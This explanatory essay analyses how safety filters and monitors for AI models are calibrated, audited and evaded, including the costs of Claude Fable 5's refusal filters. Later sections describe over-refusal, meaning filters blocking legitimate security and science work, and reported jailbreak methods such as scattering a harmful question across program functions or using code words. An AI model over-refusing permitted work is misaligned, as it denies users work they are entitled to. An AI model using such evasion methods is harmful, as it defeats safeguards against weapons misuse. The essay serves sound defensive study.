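*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) routes decisions between a primary model, meant to be helpful or cheap, and a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. The primary model scores each possible answer. If the top-scoring answer leads by a wide enough margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the answers with scores close to the top. Conformal risk control sets the margin so that the average loss in safety or accuracy, compared with asking the guardian, stays within a limit.

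The test of the safety version used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies. It included only prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one, which made it harder than ordinary traffic. The primary model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower harm rating. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and "excess harm" is the average difference between the chosen reply's rating and the safer reply's.

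| Limit on excess harm | Observed excess harm | Chose the more helpful reply | Sent to the guardian |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guardian | 0.68 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 44.3% | 35.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 21.4% | 91.8% |

The system met its limits, but mostly by relying on the guardian. At the 0.30 limit, the system chose the more helpful reply only 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing.

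A better primary model makes more difference. On factual questions, with accuracy allowed to fall at most 5 percentage points below the guardian's, the system sent 79% of questions to the guardian when the primary model was GPT-4.1 nano and 24% when it was the stronger GPT-4.1 mini.

Proxy certificates replace a slow check with a fast one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, study attacks that change an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Randomized smoothing, an existing method, can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the label, but it runs the classifier about 2,000 times per image. The proxy runs it once, on a noisy copy of the image, and approves the label if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run randomized smoothing on a few hundred images and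 limit how often the proxy approves images that smoothing cannot certify.

They capped false approvals, where the proxy approves a label that an attack has changed, at 5% of all images. For small changes to ImageNet pictures, the expensive method certified 70% of images and the proxy approved 56%, with a measured error of 2.3%. When the expensive method also checked every image that the proxy rejected, the combined system approved 72% and used 60% fewer classifier runs for certification than the expensive method alone. This second check cannot catch false approvals because it runs only on images that the proxy rejected.

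The 5% cap is also looser than it may appear, because its denominator includes rejected images. If the proxy approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong within the cap. For larger changes, where it approved only 29% of images, up to 17% of its approvals could be wrong.

In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Uddin and Bauer (2026) limit the error rate among approved cases instead. Their router reads a question and sends it either to a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, or to GPT-4, which costs about 25 times as much. A question is "unsafe" if the cheap model would get it wrong and GPT-4 would get it right. The router is designed to keep the unsafe share of the questions it sends to the cheap model below a limit, with 90% confidence.

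| | Limit | Sent to cheap model | Unsafe share of those | Unsafe share if all were sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 30% | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35.4% |
| General knowledge | 20% | 90.3% | 19.1% | 21.6% |

Ordinary tuning sent 59.6% of the mathematics questions to the cheap model, but 31.7% of those were unsafe, which exceeded the limit. The calibrated router met both limits, although they are loose for a safety guarantee. It tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, but it doesn't divide the allowed 10% chance of failure among them, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, so the true chance of exceeding a limit may be higher than 10%.

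Uddin and Bauer also give a useful test of whether a limit is achievable. With *b* for the unsafe share of all cases and *α* for the limit on the unsafe share of approved cases, some threshold must satisfy

(share of safe cases approved) / (share of unsafe cases approved) ≥ [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *α*)/*α*].

If 10% of all cases are unsafe and no more than 1% of approved cases may be, the check has to approve safe cases at no less than 11 times the rate of unsafe ones. If half of all cases are unsafe, the ratio has to be at least 99.

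A system can also respond to a doubtful output by trying again. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guardrail model scores the answer each time the language model completes a claim. If the score suggests a risk, the system deletes the latest claim and generates a new one. If it gets stuck, it perturbs the model's internal state to produce more varied text. With average risk limited to 0.10, every certified setting stayed below the limit on two sets of harmful requests, even when the requests included added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. An answer took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the system reused earlier computation. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and resulted in a higher risk.

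However, the risk in this guarantee is measured by the guardrail's own score, so a harmful answer that the guardrail wrongly scores as safe also counts as safe in the results. Llama Guard 3, the default guardrail in these experiments, missed 46% of the attacks in the AgentDojo test described earlier.

Trying again after a rejection can also let more unsafe answers through. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the basic method produces the same mix of answers as sampling from the original model and keeping only those the guardrail accepts. Suppose an attack makes 90% of a model's answers unsafe, and the guardrail misses 5% of unsafe answers and rejects 1% of safe ones. A system that refuses after the first rejection gives an unsafe answer 4.5% of the time, while one that keeps trying until the guardrail accepts an answer does so 31% of the time.

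### Whether abstaining only moves the problem

A reviewer can also be wrong, but these experiments mostly don't test that. Overman and Bayati's safety guardian reads the harm ratings directly, so it always picks the safer reply. Uddin and Bauer count a question as safe for the cheap model whenever GPT-4 would also get it wrong.

When reviewers make mistakes, stricter caps can increase the total share of unsafe cases missed. In the first two-threshold example, suppose reviewers miss 10% of the unsafe cases they see. With caps of 5%, the check misses 5% of unsafe cases and the reviewers miss another 3.1%, for a total of 8.1%. Caps of 1% reduce the total to 7.2%, but caps of 0.1% raise it to 8.7%. With the strictest caps, the check abstains on many unsafe cases that it would otherwise have flagged, and the reviewers then clear some of them.

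The same reviewers would also change which requests the cost rule sends to review. With costs of 1,000 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a review, a perfect reviewer should see requests with a chance of harm between 0.01% and 90%. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful requests, the upper limit falls to about 0.9%, even if they never block a harmless one. Above that limit, blocking the request without review has a lower expected cost.

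Review time is limited as well. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day that abstained on 62% of them would need about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours a day at one minute per request. Rushed reviewers would presumably miss more. Li and colleagues also count flagged patients as review work, since a doctor still has to look at them. A developer who counts only abstentions will underestimate the workload if people also check flagged requests.

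A check that abstains on every case meets any pair of caps on the two error rates, and real systems can abstain almost that often. When Li and colleagues set separate error limits for patients with and without the outcome, the system released fewer patients who had it, but only by sending nearly everyone to review. They interpret this as a sign of too few labelled cases to support releasing patients, not as evidence that the system was safe. Kalan and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a rule that exactly meets both caps never abstains, while any available rule that stays strictly below them must abstain on every case.

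The objection is therefore right about guarantees that don't specify coverage. A developer can answer it by committing to a minimum coverage and measuring the misses and false alarms of the whole system, including its reviewers. Abstention is worthwhile if there are few enough doubtful cases to review properly and the reviewer judges them more accurately than the check does, perhaps because a person can ask the user a question.

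If a classifier or monitor abstains and refers a case for review, the designer still has to decide what happens until the review is finished. Holding an agent's action until someone approves it treats the action as unsafe by default, while letting it proceed and reviewing it afterwards treats it as safe. A chatbot can answer with a weaker model in the meantime. An evaluator can report that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out", but someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

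## When the guarantee stops holding

Every calibration method described so far assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable. Nobody can confirm this when setting the threshold, because the future cases do not exist yet. If the assumption fails, the threshold stays the same but the true error rate changes.

### Drift and evasion

A cap on false alarms depends on safe cases staying the same, and a cap on misses depends on unsafe cases staying the same. Harmless traffic drifts as users, products and the news change, which can be enough to break a cap. In one case, a change in the source of the emails pushed a phishing filter's false alarms over its 1% limit. A cap on misses is less secure, because people with harmful requests try to make them look harmless and can learn from each refusal, while people with harmless requests aren't trying to look harmful. Pfrommer, Anderson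 and colleagues (2023) note in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that real attacks often have this one-sided form: a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail, not the reverse.

Harmful requests also vary widely even when nobody is trying to evade a particular filter. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. He trained it on 16 of 17 prompt collections and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. The classifier missed between 1% and 57% of prompts on the six collections that were entirely malicious, and flagged between 0.4% and 17% on the five that were entirely harmless. Fomin did not choose the threshold to balance the two errors, so their levels are hard to compare, but the wider range of miss rates suggests that performance on one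 kind of attack poorly predicts performance on another.

Ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem because the classifier had trained on other examples from the same collections. Under those conditions, it flagged 0.8% of the harmless Enron emails, compared with 17.4% when it had trained on none of them. For a collection of attempts to extract a password, the share it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. As with the phishing filters, this may be partly because the classifier had learned to recognize the collections instead of the attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated the difference.

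### How far the error rate can move

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

"The filter clears the request" is one such event. Suppose its probability among unsafe requests was at most *α* at calibration, and the distribution of unsafe requests has since moved by a total variation distance of *ε*. The probability of that event cannot have changed by more than *ε*, so

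miss rate ≤ *α* + *ε*.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the same limit for conformal prediction in general. The limit also applies to false alarms when *ε* is measured on safe requests.

| Cap at calibration | Limit if *ε* = 1% | Limit if *ε* = 5% | Limit if *ε* = 20% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 21% |
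| 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |

The same shift can cause a larger relative increase in error under a strict cap than under a loose one. A shift of 1% can raise a 5% error rate to 6%, an increase of a fifth, but it can raise a 0.1% error rate to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

The limit is the worst case, and how close the actual error rate comes to it depends on why the data changed. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are now of a kind that was absent from the calibration set, and the rest are as before. If the filter clears all the new ones, it misses 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24% of harmful requests, almost the full 25%. New kinds of harmless request rarely push the false-alarm rate this far above its cap, since most of them still look harmless. For misses, the worst case is a realistic forecast because attackers switch from methods that fail to ones that work.

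Operators also have to measure the distance within the class the guarantee covers. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and all of the harmful requests change, traffic as a whole shifts by at most 0.1%. An operator who watches only overall statistics would probably not notice, even though *ε* for the harmful requests could be 100%, which would make the cap on misses worthless.

In practice, *ε* is usually unknown, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without access to the underlying distributions. The limit can also be far too pessimistic, because it allows for changes that have no effect on the check. A threshold filter is affected only by how many scores fall on each side of the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples,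 limits based on total variation guarantee nothing, while the tighter limits still support a 90% guarantee for large samples. Measuring that gap for misses would still require a sample of current harmful requests.

### Misses that nobody records

A developer could detect a rise in the miss rate by checking what the filter clears. But reviewers mostly look at what it flags, so the records contain many confirmed catches and few misses.

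Recalibrating a filter only on the harmful requests it flagged makes it miss more of them. Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful requests. The developer collects the harmful requests it flagged and resets the threshold to miss 5% of those. The filter now misses 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 24% of all harmful requests. After five rounds it misses 38%, although the recorded miss rate is 5% every time.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of cleared traffic, which is expensive when harm is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) discusses this problem for social media platforms, where violations might make up 1 in 1,000 of the posts left up. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 labels.

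They tested a method that requires less labelling, using 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. A simple keyword filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, though its accuracy was nearly 95%. To estimate how many it had missed, they grouped the comments it had cleared by a separate classifier's scores, labelled a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. At best, this halved the number of labels needed. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people supply the labels.

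Complaints can also put a lower bound on each kind of error, even though the people who complain are not a representative sample, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, then removes another 140,000 after confirming users' reports. Even if every original removal was right, the platform initially missed at least 12.3% of violations (140,000 of 1,140,000). This holds only if the first figure includes every route by which the platform removes such posts. Successful appeals similarly put a lower bound on wrongful removals.

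A small number of complaints proves nothing, because users may not complain or the platform may reject their complaints. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to report "no contradiction detected" instead of a clean result. The difference in how likely people are to report the two errors is larger in private chatbot conversations than on social media. A user who is wrongly refused knows it and has a reason to object, but when a harmful request gets through, usually only the person who wanted the answer sees it.

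### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest repair is to recalibrate on new labelled cases. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, did this for a model that withholds doubtful answers to mathematics problems. With its threshold recalibrated for a harder set of problems, the model answered 5.8% of them wrongly, within its 6.5% limit. When it withheld no answers, it answered 30.3% wrongly. A developer of a misuse filter can do the same only after finding enough examples of the new misuse.

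**Weighted methods** reuse the old calibration set but give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of calibration example *i*, *L*ᵢ its loss and *w* the weight of the new case, the version in Angelopoulos and colleagues' paper chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(Σ*w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *wB*) / (Σ*w*ᵢ + *w*) ≤ *α*.

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal risk control rule.

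Suppose 180 of 200 unsafe calibration examples are in English and 20 are in other languages, but half of the harmful requests are now in other languages. Each English example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each non-English example gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Under a 5% cap, the unweighted rule allows 9 misses, which could all be among the 20 non-English examples. When the new request is non-English, the weighted rule allows only 1 non-English miss or 9 English ones.

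The weights must be correct, and the chance that a given request is harmful must not have changed. A developer can estimate the weights without labels by training a classifier to tell old traffic from new. But if harmful requests are a tiny fraction of traffic, that classifier will mostly learn how the harmless requests changed. The old data must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the new data, because no weight can make up for an attack that has no calibration examples.

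*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a version that uses weights fixed in advance, so the new distribution doesn't have to be estimated. Coverage then falls by at most a weighted sum of the total variation distances between each calibration example and the new case. This sum is small if the developer correctly guesses which examples have become unrepresentative, perhaps because they are old, and gives them little weight.

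**Adaptive methods** keep adjusting the threshold during use, tightening it after an error and loosening it slightly after a correct decision. They can handle gradual drift well. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds in 25 settings where the data changed over time. The fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 settings and the adaptive one in only 1. On entirely different datasets, both exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The model's underlying error rate on those datasets was 40% to 84%, so it could meet the 10% limit only by abstaining on almost everything.

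An adaptive threshold can also fail when cases arrive in an unfavorable order. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged medical and mathematics questions into 16 deliberately difficult sequences. Standard adaptive conformal inference exceeded its limit in 15 of them, and ordinary conformal risk control did so in 4. The paper's method is meant to guarantee the limit at every point in the sequence. It never exceeded the limit, but it abstained on every question in 9 of the 16 sequences.

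In those tests, an automatic checker marked each answer right or wrong. A misuse filter has no such checker, and if the system counts every unrecorded miss as a correct decision, it will steadily loosen the threshold. Adaptive methods are therefore better suited to capping false alarms, since wrongly blocked users can appeal.

**Adversarially robust methods** assume an attacker will alter the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration example's loss with the worst loss that any allowed alteration could cause. A harmful example then counts as a miss if any of those alterations would get it past the filter. The guarantee requires the unaltered cases to be exchangeable and the attacker to make only allowed alterations. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same two assumptions.

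For images, the allowed alterations might be all pixel changes below a certain size. Text is harder, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A robust method can cover a limited number of inserted or deleted words, but this gives little assurance about a request that someone writes from scratch. The difficulty also affects agents. Rahman and colleagues found that a fixed threshold exceeded its limit when they selected the successful attacks that were hardest to detect.

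### An audit of certified thresholds

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often thresholds let error rates exceed their stated limits. They used simulated data and two real tasks: detecting faulty machines from their sounds and detecting AI-generated images. Each system accepts an input or abstains, and the limit caps the share of accepted inputs that are errors, such as a fake image accepted as real.

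They compared ordinary tuning, which they call the naive rule, with three certified rules based on the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and betting upper confidence bounds. The betting bound was almost as tight as Clopper–Pearson and also works for losses that come in degrees. The certified rules had 90% confidence, so they could exceed the limit in up to 10% of runs.

With 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit, the naive rule exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of simulated runs, depending on the base rate. On real data, it did so in up to 68% of random splits. When the calibration and test data were exchangeable, the certified rules exceeded their limits in only 4 of 6,600 runs, but often by accepting very little. For the machine sounds, where the detectors were weak, they accepted almost nothing at limits of 20% or below.

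Zhou and Wang then deliberately broke exchangeability. They simulated six groups that differed in base rate and in how well the scores separated good cases from bad. In the first version, both calibration and test data came from all six groups. In the second, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table shows how often the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded its limit.

| Limit | Same groups | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, strictest threshold |
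|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The last column shows the results of calculating a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. This repair worked in this experiment but has no formal guarantee for unseen groups. It also reduced the share of inputs accepted at the 10% limit from 62% to 2%.

The results on real data were more mixed. The Clopper–Pearson rule is allowed to exceed the limit in up to 10% of runs. With unseen machine types and a 40% limit, it did so in 18% to 26% of runs for three of the four scoring methods. With unseen image generators and limits of 10% and 20%, it did so in at most 6% of runs.

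An average over runs understates the danger if someone can choose the test cases. With its limit set at 20%, the image detector never exceeded that limit when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded it in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the detector, but someone who was would use the hardest generators, so the result with all three is the most relevant for a misuse filter. The audit did not test language models, but developers use the same statistical rules to calibrate filters for them.

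### Average-case guarantees and worst-case proofs

A 5% cap on misses limits the average miss rate, so the same 5% of unsafe requests can get through every time. If one of those requests becomes more common, the miss rate can rise above 5%. A worst-case proof covers every input in a defined set, however often each one occurs, so it still holds when the traffic within that set changes.

Such proofs come from sound checks. A check that certifies safety is sound if everything it clears is safe, which means it has no misses. It is complete if it clears everything that is safe, which means it has no false alarms. A check that blocks everything is sound but far from complete. The robustness certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues approximate with their proxy are also sound but incomplete, since an image that doesn't get one may or may not be vulnerable.

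A one-sided proof can take less computation. Attackers want harmful inputs to look harmless, so Pfrommer and colleagues prove robustness only for the class that attackers want to escape, such as malware. They design the network so that a simple formula gives the size of change it can withstand. On malware and image data, this took far less computation than competing methods. The proof covers only changes up to the size the formula gives.

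### Holes in a guardrail's internal representation

Kezins and colleagues work inside the classifier, so they don't have to define a set of harmful texts. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called the prompt's internal representation. The classifier's last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers took the representations of 10,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, and enclosed them in a hyper-rectangle, a box in many dimensions, which they rotated to fit the points closely.

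They then asked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. Because the score always rises with the weighted total, only one corner needs checking. If *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lowest and highest values in dimension *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight and *b* the constant, the lowest possible total is

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

If the score at that corner is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box, and the proof is complete. If not, the classifier would clear at least one point in the box.

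All three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, had a hole in every box, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts. This held at both the balanced threshold and the stricter one that had eliminated misses in testing. The Llama classifier had holes even though, in that test, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.4% of the time. The figures were 95.6% for BERT and 82.3% for GPT-2.

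A hole may not match any prompt that someone could write. Suppose there are only two dimensions and the total is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1. Harmful prompts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both have a total of 3 and a score of 0.95. The smallest upright box around them also includes the corner (1, 4), where the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. That score is below a threshold of 0.5, so the box has a hole, even though the classifier catches both prompts and there may be no text at that corner. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert a hole back into text to check whether such a prompt exists.

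The very low-scoring harmful prompts described earlier were among those used to draw the boxes. They are real failures, but including them makes the result for the single large boxes less surprising. A box around all 10,000 prompts must have a hole if the classifier clears even one of them, and scoring the prompts individually would have revealed the same problem. The smaller boxes are a more informative test because the clustering could have left those prompts out.

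The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated the share of each distribution that the classifier would flag. At the balanced threshold, this was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the stricter threshold, it was 98% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 100% for BERT. These are again average-case figures, and they depend on how well the distributions fit the points. For Llama, the researchers had too few examples to model how the dimensions vary together.

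The researchers' definition of a harmful region covers only toxicity. Weapons, privacy violations and self-harm were not in the sample, so the method provides no certificate for them. The proof also covers only the classifier's last step, not the much larger network that turns text into a representation. Even a box without holes would not guarantee that the classifier catches a harmful prompt that the network places outside it. When the researchers drew Llama's single box from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested it on 100 others, 77 of the 100 fell outside.

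## Refusal filters and the cost of a wide safety margin

Claude Fable 5 has refusal filters that certify safety by default, and both Anthropic and outside testers have published evidence on their drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). At launch, when a filter flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations.

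### How the safety margin works

Because of the safety margin, a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin reduces misses and also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones score 60 or more. An attacker then finds a wording that lowers every score by 20. If the filter blocks at 60, harmful requests that would have scored between 60 and 80 now get through. If it blocks at 30, the only additional requests that get through are those that would have scored between 30 and 50, which are all in the margin. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests in the margin. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behavior,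 and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was minor.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.)

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter did |
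|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Aimed to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Aimed to block everything until Anthropic could limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allowed many requests but blocked "a large fraction" |
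| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Aimed to allow everything, with some false alarms |

Much of the margin consists of low-risk dual-use requests. High-risk requests are outside it because Anthropic intends to block them whoever sends them. The filter could therefore refuse every high-risk request from a penetration tester with a signed contract, and Anthropic would count none of those refusals as false alarms. Because of this labelling choice, the measured false-alarm rate understates how often the filter blocks legitimate work.

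### The June 2026 retraining

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

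Anthropic found that this miss gave attackers little they did not already have. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

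The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is not evidence about new ones. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, so outsiders cannot work out how many false alarms it accepted for each miss it prevented. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes this to the filter. Paddo writes that a rerun of the BridgeBench benchmark showed that the model had not changed but that the hardest tasks were going to Opus 4.8.

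Under the cost rule, extra false alarms are hard to justify when the miss they prevent is nearly harmless, and here an attacker could have obtained the same output from the fallback model. The retraining makes more sense as a step needed to bring the whole model back online. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anyone can now get much of what the Amazon researchers extracted with special prompts just by asking, although the filter still blocks exploits.

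### Cascades

Constitutional Classifiers++, the weapons filter described earlier, is a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues set its first stage, which uses little compute, to avoid misses and its second stage, which uses more, to avoid false alarms.

If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of unsafe exchanges, and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those it receives, then

miss rate of the cascade = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

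If *m*₁ is 1% and *m*₂ is 4%, the cascade misses about 5%. If *m*₁ were 20%, the cascade would miss at least 20% no matter how good the second classifier was, which is why the first stage has to flag so much.

Constitutional Classifiers++ is the successor to a 2025 system. Both are named after a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 2025 version also checked the user's messages and the model's replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model replace chemical names with terms such as "food flavorings". The newer system checks each reply together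 with the request that led to it, which makes such code words easier to detect.

In its final form, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply, so running it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it again. The final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on, so nearly all of those exchanges would still have received a normal answer.

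When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 system, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The original study reported 0.38%, nearly eight times the new system's rate, but that comparison mixes results from two studies. The table compares the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

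| System | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

In this comparison, the final system refuses about a third less traffic than the older design and slightly more than the two-stage cascade, which has no probe. The clearest gain is in cost. The evidence that the probe improved robustness is thin because the second-to-last column is based on very few events. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade and one in the final system. At the cascade's rate, they would have expected to find 1.7 in their roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system, so finding one could easily be luck.

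These measured rates are not guarantees. The 0.05% covers one month of traffic to one model, and it is a share of all traffic, although Anthropic's summary presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are rare. A developer could turn this rate into a guaranteed cap on false alarms fairly easily, since harmless traffic is plentiful. The results on attacks are harder to turn into a guarantee, because future attackers will not draw their prompts from the same distribution as the testers. No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

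Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has the same basic design. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a probe flags any traffic related to cybersecurity, and a second classifier then decides whether to block it. Yet Fable's filters interrupt far more work than 0.05% of traffic would suggest. Constitutional Classifiers++ screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary users rarely discuss, while Fable's filters cover much of the work of two professions. A cascade reduces false alarms caused by a weak classifier, but not those caused by a decision to block a broad subject.

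### How much usefulness users lose

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Outside evaluators found very different rates, depending on their prompts. The newsletter *The Batch* collected several of their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Where the requests came from | Share refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's early usage data | Under 5% of sessions |
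| Artificial Analysis's index of ten general tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test across academic subjects | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

The average interruption rate can be low even when a filter interrupts almost all of one profession's sessions. Suppose 2% of sessions are about computer security, and the filter interrupts 90% of those and 1% of all others. The overall rate is only 2.8%. With an average of 5%, any group that makes up less than 5% of sessions could have every session interrupted. The security company CovertSwarm made the same point about Anthropic's 5% figure in *Claude Fable 5*, writing that most office workers would hardly notice the 5%, but for people in security "that 5% is the job".

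Counting sessions hides something else. A session with one interruption counts the same as a session in which the filter blocked every request.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with each refusal counted as a failure.

| | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vals Index, a mix of professional tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
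| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, but the science score fell by more than a third. The 37.6-percentage-point difference on GPQA Diamond is roughly the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share.

The same figures show that the harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Someone using Anthropic's own apps would have lost little on these questions, because the apps fall back to Opus 4.8, which usually answered them correctly. A company that had built Fable 5 into its own software would have received no answer to more than a third of them, unless it had set up its own fallback. The models differ more on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8,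 although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

The filters can also affect work outside their subject. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 technical tasks, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity filter intervened. According to paddo, the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance, and has no cybersecurity tasks. The difference is three or four tasks, and some of it may be chance, since each score has a standard error of about two points.

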